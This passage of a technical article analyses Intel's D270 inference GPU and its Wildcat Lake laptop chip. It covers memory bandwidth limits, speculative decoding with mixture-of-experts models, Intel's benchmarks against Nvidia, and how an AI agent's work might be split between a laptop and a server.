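The partner card needs by far the least power but generates text the slowest. It would suit a company with a few dozen employees who occasionally use a large model. A company with hundreds of busy agents would do better with several smaller cards, because each one adds bandwidth as well as memory.

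According to ServerNews' *Анонсирован Intel GPU D270, оптимизированный для инференса агентного ИИ* (2026), Intel considers memory capacity per watt and per dollar more important than peak bandwidth for work with a lot of decoding. This is odd, because decoding is the phase that bandwidth limits most. More memory helps decoding indirectly by letting the operator serve more users each time the card reads the weights, but once everything fits, extra capacity doesn't make any user's answer arrive sooner.

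### Speculative decoding

Intel addresses the bandwidth limit with speculative decoding, which lets a model write several tokens per pass. A small, fast "draft" model guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all at once, the way it reads a prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. The usual method of checking doesn't change the quality of the answer.

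Suppose the large model has written "The refund test", and the draft model proposes "fails because the rate". If the large model accepts "fails because the" but replaces "rate" with "tax", one pass produces four tokens. The draft model can also propose a tree of alternatives, such as both "fails" and "failed" as the next word, so that one wrong guess doesn't waste the whole pass.

Mohan and Jiang report 2.9 to 4.9 tokens per pass for mixture-of-experts models when the model checks a tree of eight tokens. They argue that this turns decode into "a compute problem", which a card with 870 calculations per byte can handle well. Doubling the tree size doubles the calculations but produces only 1.39 times as many tokens, so larger trees soon stop being worthwhile.

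The numbers come from published collections of draft models and technical papers, not from Intel's measurements on Crescent Island. They are counts of accepted tokens, not measurements of speed. For a dense model, this makes little difference, because the card has to read all the weights anyway and checking eight tokens takes hardly more time than writing one. A speedup of three to five times is then plausible, minus the time the draft model takes.

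A mixture-of-experts model may need different experts for each of the eight tokens, and the card has to read all of them. In Kimi K2, a single token leaves any given expert unused with a probability of 376 / 384. If the tokens chose their experts at random, the number of different experts needed in each layer would be

384 × (1 − (376 / 384)⁸) ≈ 60

That is more than seven times the eight experts needed for one token. With the shared weights included, the card would read 167 gigabytes instead of 32, and a pass would take five times as long. The table shows the results for one user at 1.5 terabytes per second.

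| | Experts read per layer | Weights read per pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speculative decoding | 8 | 32 GB | 47 |
| Eight tokens, all with the same experts | 8 | 32 GB | 136–230 |
| Eight tokens, partly the same experts | 30 | 90 GB | 48–82 |
| Eight tokens, experts chosen at random | 60 | 167 GB | 26–44 |

In the last case, speculative decoding makes the model slower. Real tokens in the same sentence probably share more experts than random ones, so the true result should lie in between, and an operator would have to measure it for each model. But for a single user, producing 2.9 to 4.9 tokens per pass clearly doesn't increase speed by the same factor.

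Intel's argument works better for a busy server. If the server generates text for 64 users at once and the experts are again chosen at random, one token per user requires 284 of the 384 experts in each layer. Eight tokens per user require nearly all 384. The amount to read grows by only about a third, while the number of tokens produced grows three to five times. Eight D270 cards would need about 85 milliseconds per pass to read the weights and, at their peak speed, only 3 milliseconds for the calculations. The processor also has to read each user's KV cache only once for all eight tokens, which helps with long conversations.

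### The November tests

Intel published test results for the D270 at the SC26 conference in November. It compared the D270 with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a card with 96 gigabytes of GDDR7, the type of memory used in gaming graphics cards.

Four of the tests price options. An option is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. The holder can use a European option only on its last day but can use an American option earlier. The Black-Scholes test computes a price from a formula. The binomial test works backward through a tree of possible price changes. The two Monte Carlo tests simulate many random price paths and average the payoffs.

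*Intel Benchmarks Show 350W GPU D270 Beating NVIDIA’s RTX PRO 6000* (Killian, 2026) reports that the D270 was 5.9 times as fast in the European Monte Carlo test and 1.92 times as fast in the American one. Guerrero gives ratios of 5.6 and 4.6 for the other two tests. HardverFokusz.hu reports an average of 4.5, which is the arithmetic mean of the four ratios. The geometric mean, which suits ratios better, is 4.1.

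These tests use FP64, or 64-bit floating-point numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits, so once a running total reaches 16.8 million, adding 1 no longer changes it. A simulation that adds up millions of small payoffs can therefore produce a total that is too low, and banks often use 64 bits as a precaution.

Each core of the D270 can do 64 multiply-adds per cycle in FP64, eight times as many as in Intel's previous GPU designs. Counting each multiply-add as two calculations, 32 cores at 2.5 GHz do 32 × 64 × 2 × 2.5 billion, or 10.2 trillion FP64 calculations per second. Nvidia's graphics chips have very little FP64 hardware, since games and AI don't need it, and typically run FP64 at 1/64 of their FP32 speed. A chip that does 120 trillion calculations per second in FP32, roughly what the RTX PRO 6000 can do, does about 1.9 trillion in FP64. The D270 is 5.4 times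 as fast as that, which is close to the results of three of the four tests.

American options are harder to simulate because the program has to decide at many points on each path whether to exercise the option early. This usually means storing the paths and going through them again, so memory bandwidth probably matters more. Nvidia's card has slightly more bandwidth. A billion options with five 64-bit numbers each take up only 40 gigabytes, which fits on both cards, so the D270's larger memory seems a less likely reason for its lead, though Killian also cites it.

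Intel chose to compare the D270 with a competitor known to be weak at FP64. Nvidia's H200, an older data center GPU, does more than 30 trillion FP64 calculations per second, three times as many as the D270. The H200 also costs far more and uses far more power than a card of this class, so a bank that needs FP64 in ordinary servers may still find the D270 attractive. The financial results are irrelevant for most agents, since language models don't use FP64.

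The results for AI are much closer. Guerrero reports that the D270 has up to 29 percent lower latency than Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 and generates 12 percent more tokens per second in certain configurations. Neither Guerrero nor HardverFokusz.hu specifies the model, prompt length or number of users, so it's hard to tell how typical these results are.

A lead of 12 percent is still surprising, because Nvidia's card reads its memory at least as fast. Intel may have tested with too large a model or too many users to fit well in 96 gigabytes. In August it had compared its 160-gigabyte card with an unnamed 96-gigabyte GPU, which ServeTheHome suspected was this Nvidia card. With a small model that fits easily on both, Nvidia's card might well generate text faster.

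Power use is a stronger point for Intel. If both cards drew their rated power, Intel's would produce 1.9 times as many tokens per watt, since it would run at 1.12 times the speed on 350 watts instead of 600. But cards often draw less than their rating during decode, so only measuring the electricity used in the test could confirm this. ServeTheHome also hopes to see tokens per watt tested once the hardware ships.

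### The pairing with SambaNova

Intel also plans to use the card for only part of inference, alongside chips from another company. SambaNova, an American company, designs AI chips that it calls RDUs (reconfigurable dataflow units). In the combined system that Guerrero describes, D270 cards do the prefill, SambaNova's SN50 chips take part in the rest of the inference, and Xeon 6 or Xeon 6+ processors coordinate the work. This approach, called disaggregated inference, lets an operator use a chip with a lot of computing power to read the prompt and one with fast memory to write the response.

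The chips have to pass the KV cache between them. In the bug-fix example, the cache for the 20,000-token prompt is 3.3 gigabytes. The D270's 16-lane PCIe Gen5 connection carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the transfer takes about 0.05 seconds. Prefill takes at least 2.2 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model, so the transfer adds little delay.

Agents complicate this because they go back to prefill after every tool call. Suppose the conversation has reached 100,000 tokens and a test run adds 2,000 more. The D270 could process the new tokens in about 0.2 seconds, but it needs the cache of the whole conversation. Getting those 16.4 gigabytes back from the other chip would take 0.26 seconds, longer than the calculation, so it makes more sense for the D270 to keep its own copy. With the 70 gigabytes of weights loaded, Intel's card has room for five such caches, and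 a 480-gigabyte card has room for 25. Keeping these caches may be the best use of a large, moderately fast memory.

ServeTheHome saw the partnership as a sign that Crescent Island may really be a card for prefill. Mohan and Jiang also call it "prefill optimized". If customers agree, Intel will sell the cards mainly as part of larger systems, and SambaNova will get part of the revenue. HardverFokusz.hu reported in November that Nvidia had dropped Rubin CPX, its own planned GPU for prefill. That leaves Intel with one fewer competitor, but it also makes it less clear how many customers want separate hardware for prefill.

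The two companies can try the idea at an "agentic neocloud", a company that rents out AI hardware for agents, which they announced at Computex. In September, Intel (2026) scheduled a discussion of its early customers at the AI Infra Summit, with speakers from both companies and the investment firm Cambium Capital.

### Software, price and deliveries

Most AI software was written for Nvidia's GPUs first, so every competitor has to show that popular programs also run well on its own chips. ServerNews reports that the D270 will work with PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and running neural networks, and with vLLM and SGLang, which serve a model to many users and manage the KV caches. It will also support Triton, a language for writing kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Developers can move code from Intel's Arc Pro workstation cards to the D-series without rewriting their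 kernels.

Intel also promises that agents will run on mixed hardware without changes to their code. This is easy because most agents send text to a model over a network and don't depend on the chip that runs it. Making each new model run fast is harder. A kernel that uses only a third of the available bandwidth lowers the limit from 47 tokens per second to 16.

In November, Intel demonstrated a seismic simulation that calculates how sound waves travel through rock. The developers adapted it to the D270 in less than a month using SYCL, an open standard for programming different kinds of chips, and 90 percent of the kernels ran without special tuning. That is encouraging for scientific software, but a kernel that runs isn't necessarily fast, and language models depend on a few kernels that need a lot of tuning.

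Intel has not announced a price for the D270, so its claim about memory per dollar cannot be tested yet. If the 480-gigabyte version costs less than three of Intel's smaller cards, it will be the cheapest way to hold a very large model. Otherwise, buyers with enough slots and power can get the same memory and three times the bandwidth from the three smaller cards.

In mid-October, Intel was supplying prototypes to server makers, cloud companies and software developers, but had not yet begun mass shipments. HardverFokusz.hu also mentions liquid-cooled and dual-GPU versions.

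## Wildcat Lake: the small chip for laptops and edge devices

Wildcat Lake, or Core Series 3, is a smaller version of Panther Lake, Intel's more expensive laptop chip of 2026. Both have the same types of core and use the 18A process. Intel has usually used old designs for its low-end laptop chips. Core Series 1 and 2 reused Raptor Lake-U, made on the Intel 7 process with equipment that Intel had long since paid off, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Launches Core Series 3 “Wildcat Lake” Mobile Processors for Low-Cost Laptops* (2026).

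The full chip has two Cougar Cove P-cores, four low-power Darkmont E-cores, two Xe3 graphics cores and an NPU. (ServeTheHome's live report from Hot Chips calls the P-cores Panther Cove, like those in Diamond Rapids, but the launch coverage calls them Cougar Cove.) The largest Panther Lake has 16 CPU cores and 12 graphics cores. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's *Intel launches Wildcat Lake as Core Series 3 for value laptops* (2026).

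| Model | CPU cores | NPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 7 360 and 350 | 2 P + 4 E | 17 TOPS | 2 Xe cores, 21 TOPS |
| Core 5 330 and 320 | 2 P + 4 E | 16 TOPS | 2 Xe cores, 20 TOPS |
| Core 5 315 | 2 P + 4 E | 15 TOPS | 2 Xe cores, 18 TOPS |
| Core 5 305 (edge only) | 2 P + 4 E | None | 1 Xe core, 9 TOPS |
| Core 3 304 | 1 P + 4 E | 15 TOPS | 1 Xe core, 9 TOPS |

### Two dies in a cheap package

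One of Wildcat Lake's two dies holds the CPU cores, graphics, NPU and memory controller, and the other handles external connections. CNX Software's *Intel Core Series 3 “Wildcat Lake” processor family launched for entry-level laptops* (2026) lists six PCIe Gen4 lanes, two Thunderbolt 4 ports and Wi-Fi 7 among these connections. TSMC makes the second die on N6, an older process.

Intel uses Foveros packaging to attach Panther Lake's dies to a silicon base die, but that was too expensive for Wildcat Lake, a budget chip. Lead engineer Lance Hacking said at Hot Chips that Intel had to choose between a single die and several dies in a basic package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details cutting-edge tech in entry-level Wildcat Lake* (2026). Two dies on an ordinary organic substrate proved the better choice, partly because of manufacturing costs and partly because of the circuit designs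 Intel had available.

The solder bumps on this substrate are 110 micrometres apart, compared with 36 in Panther Lake, so the same area holds about a ninth as many connections. Lilly (2026) reports in *Intel Details Wildcat Lake Cost Savings With 38% Smaller Compute Die* that the link between the dies takes up 70 percent more area than Panther Lake's. The link would have needed far more area if Intel hadn't also reduced the traffic it carries by including fewer PCIe lanes and not supporting the most demanding displays.

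Wildcat Lake is Intel's first processor to use the UCIe standard for this link. Raptor Lake-U also had two dies in a cheap package, but an older Intel connection joined them, and one reader of Tom's Hardware called UCIe a minor change for that reason. Intel ran each wire at 8 billion transfers per second, half the speed planned for Diamond Rapids. Errors are so rare at this speed that the link needs no circuits to correct them or resend data, but it needs more wires at the lower speed.

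The display caused more trouble because many cheap laptop screens can't store a picture, so the processor has to send it again for every refresh, even when nothing has changed. At 1,920 by 1,200 pixels, three bytes per pixel and 60 refreshes per second, that is about 415 megabytes per second between the two dies. Intel added a buffer that collects display data so that the link can send it in bursts and sleep in between. This and other power-saving measures cut the link's idle power by a factor of up to eight.

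Intel also saved money on the silicon. The compute die is 38 percent smaller than Panther Lake's, and the other die is 15 percent smaller. Intel removed ray tracing, camera connections and a lot of cache, and it halved the width of the memory bus, which makes laptops cheaper to build. It also sells partly defective dies as lower models, such as the Core 3 304 with its single P-core. ServeTheHome understood from the talk that about 29 percent of compute dies can be recovered this way. Lilly instead applies that figure to the die area affected by defects, and neither measure gives the chip's yield.

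### TOPS and the Copilot+ threshold

To calculate TOPS, a manufacturer multiplies the number of multiply-add circuits by two and then by the clock speed. An NPU with 4,096 such circuits running at 2.08 GHz would reach 4,096 × 2 × 2.08 billion, or about 17 trillion operations per second. This is a peak, reached only when every circuit has work in every cycle. It also depends on the number format, which for these chips is usually INT8.

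Microsoft's Copilot+ PC label is for Windows computers that can run a certain set of AI features locally, and it requires an NPU with at least 40 TOPS. Panther Lake's NPU reaches 50 TOPS. Intel gave Wildcat Lake's NPU fewer compute engines, which saved silicon but left it at less than half of Microsoft's minimum.

Intel advertises 40 "platform TOPS", of which 21 come from the GPU and about 2 from the CPU cores. Microsoft counts only the NPU, probably because Copilot+ features may run in the background for hours, and a GPU uses more power and is often busy with other work.

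Some lighter features still work. TWiT.tv's *Intel Wildcat Lake Laptops Reviewed* (2026) mentions basic webcam effects and the Paint and Photos tools that erase objects or remove a background. The Raptor Lake-U chips had no NPU, so this is an improvement for owners of older budget laptops.

### How fast it can write

TOPS is a poor guide to how fast a chip generates text, because decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth. ServeTheHome reports that Wildcat Lake's memory bus is 64 bits wide, so it carries 8 bytes per transfer. The fastest memory the chip supports, LPDDR5X-7467, makes 7,467 million transfers per second, which gives a bandwidth of 59.7 gigabytes per second, about half of Panther Lake's.

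A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so the chip can generate at most 59.7 / 1.5 ≈ 40 tokens per second. The table lists the corresponding limits for other models.

| Model, at 4 bits per weight | Weights stored | Weights read per token | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 40 tokens/s |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 4 GB | 15 tokens/s |
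| 30 billion, with 3 billion active | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 40 tokens/s |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 35 GB | 1.7 tokens/s |

The mixture-of-experts model in the third row stores ten times as many parameters as the model in the first, with the same speed limit. But it needs a laptop with perhaps 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, and memory was expensive in 2026. The chip supports up to 48 gigabytes of LPDDR5X or 64 of DDR5, but the cheap laptop in TechRadar's *Chuwi UniBook review* has 8, which its owner can't upgrade, and Windows needs much of that.

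LinuxLinks' *Beelink EQi 304 Mini PC* describes a test of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about 1.2 billion parameters, on the NPU of a Core 3 304. In a 4-bit format, the model generated 34 tokens per second. The computer had slower memory, LPDDR5-6400 on a 64-bit bus, with a maximum bandwidth of 51.2 gigabytes per second. If all the weights take up 4 bits, the model is about 0.6 gigabytes and memory bandwidth limits it to 85 tokens per second, so the NPU reached 40 percent of that limit.

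Part of that gap is normal. In LinuxLinks' *Beelink EQi 304 Mini PC Review*, one memory test of the same machine measured about 33 gigabytes per second and another, which only fills memory with a fixed value, 49.4. The second number also supports the 64-bit bus width, as it lies just under the 51.2 maximum. (The review counts the machine among those with dual-channel memory, but two full channels would allow 102.)

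At the same efficiency, a 3-billion-parameter model would generate about 14 tokens per second on this computer and 16 with the fastest memory. Both speeds are faster than most people read but far below the theoretical 40. Using the GPU or better software might bring the speed closer to 40.

LinuxLinks ran the same model on a Panther Lake computer, whose NPU is rated at 50 TOPS, compared with 15 for Wildcat Lake. Panther Lake generated tokens 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the difference in the two chips' memory bandwidth and well below the 3.3-fold difference in TOPS. It produced the first token 2.6 times sooner, so the TOPS rating matters more for prefill than for decode.

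The chip's main weakness is that it processes long prompts slowly. The NPU took 0.7 seconds to produce the first token with a context of about 1,000 tokens and 11 seconds with 8,000. Eight times as much text took about 15 times as long, probably in part because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Text generation also slowed to 22 tokens per second.

### Prices and reviews

By October, Wildcat Lake laptops cost from under $600 to about $1,000. Wccftech's *Beelink Introduces Three Wildcat Lake Mini PCs* gives the lower figure. The review site Notebookcheck lists the higher one for a Lenovo IdeaPad Slim 3 with the Core 7 350, and advised buyers to look at competing models first. A Beelink mini PC with 24 gigabytes of memory cost $659.

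Reviewers liked the chip's power use more than its speed. Notebookcheck found that the Core 7 350 was only 10 percent faster than the older Core 7 150U when all cores were busy, and that its graphics were slower. Intel advertises "up to 2.1x faster creation and productivity" compared with the 150U. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Notebookcheck's results, because Intel's tests include an AI vision benchmark, which favors chips with an NPU. Notebookcheck also reported that a Dell laptop with the Core 5 320 lasted over 18 hours on battery and used less than 2 watts when idle.

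In HotHardware's *Lenovo IdeaPad Slim 3i Review*, the Core 7 350 was about as fast on a single thread as Intel's previous premium laptop chips, but it finished last in Geekbench's multi-threaded test. Apple's MacBook Neo, the main competitor at this price, did significantly better in Geekbench but worse in the multi-threaded Cinebench test.

### Dividing an agent between the laptop and a server

Suppose the programmer with the refund bug wants to run the whole coding agent on a Wildcat Lake laptop, using a 3-billion-parameter model. With the smaller Llama model, the NPU processed the 8,000-token context at about 740 tokens per second. With a model 2.5 times as large, it would process roughly 300 tokens per second, so the 20,000-token prompt would take more than a minute. The agent would then need over three seconds to write its 50-token command, and a model this small is much more likely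 to choose the wrong fix than one that fills the memory of a data center GPU.

Wildcat Lake's six cores can easily handle coding tools, which kept 22 percent of one core busy on average in tests by Choi and colleagues. The files are already on the laptop, and sending a 2,000-token error log to a model elsewhere means transferring only about 8 kilobytes of text. A large test suite, however, may run faster on a server. If it needs 120 core-seconds, six cores take at least 20 seconds, while a server sandbox with 32 equally fast cores could finish in 4.

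Small models can also do useful work locally, especially with private data. An agent could use the 1-billion-parameter model to label 200 emails as urgent or not, and send only the urgent ones to a larger model. At 0.7 seconds to read each email and a few tokens for each label, the NPU would finish the job in the background in under three minutes, leaving the CPU cores and GPU free. Speech recognition and searching personal files by meaning also suit the NPU, because the inputs are short or the user can wait.

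Video is the best candidate for local processing on edge devices. In Intel's own tests, a Core 5 320 detected people and vehicles in 10 camera streams at once, compared with 3 for an older Core 3 100U. If each camera produces 4 megabits per second, sending all 10 streams to a data center would mean uploading 432 gigabytes per day. A local vision model can instead send a line of text when a delivery truck arrives, and an agent on a server can decide what to do.

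Intel also compares the Core 7 350 with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, and reports that the Intel chip handled 18 video streams and the Jetson 8. Both ran at 15 watts, although the Jetson also has a 25-watt mode. The Jetson might be faster at running a language model because it has more memory bandwidth. The test configurations list 68.3 gigabytes per second for the Jetson, while the Intel system's single DDR5-6400 module delivers at most 51.2. Intel's edge results for the chip include no tests of language models or agents.

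### Is the chip "agentic"?

Intel bases its case on what it calls hybrid AI, in which the device does some of the work and the cloud does the rest. In August, Intel argued that agentic AI will span "cloud, enterprise and edge environments" because buyers have to balance performance against cost. The email and camera examples fit this argument well because local processing keeps private data on the device, continues when the network fails and costs nothing per token beyond electricity.

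The chip's history suggests that Intel added AI agents to its intended uses later. Planning began around 2022, before coding agents were a commercial product. Intel at first wanted to leave out the GPU's XMX engines, and it cut the NPU to a third of Panther Lake's speed. Intel's launch notice in April recommended the chip to schools, families and small businesses, and didn't mention agents. Four months later, Intel presented the same hardware as part of its plan for agentic AI.

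"Agentic" is therefore more a marketing term than a description of the chip. A Wildcat Lake laptop can run an agent's tools and send text to a large model, but so can the Raptor Lake-U laptops it replaces. Wildcat Lake does add an NPU, which is useful for small models that run in the background. Buyers who want the NPU should check the exact processor, because the edge-only Core 5 305 doesn't have one.
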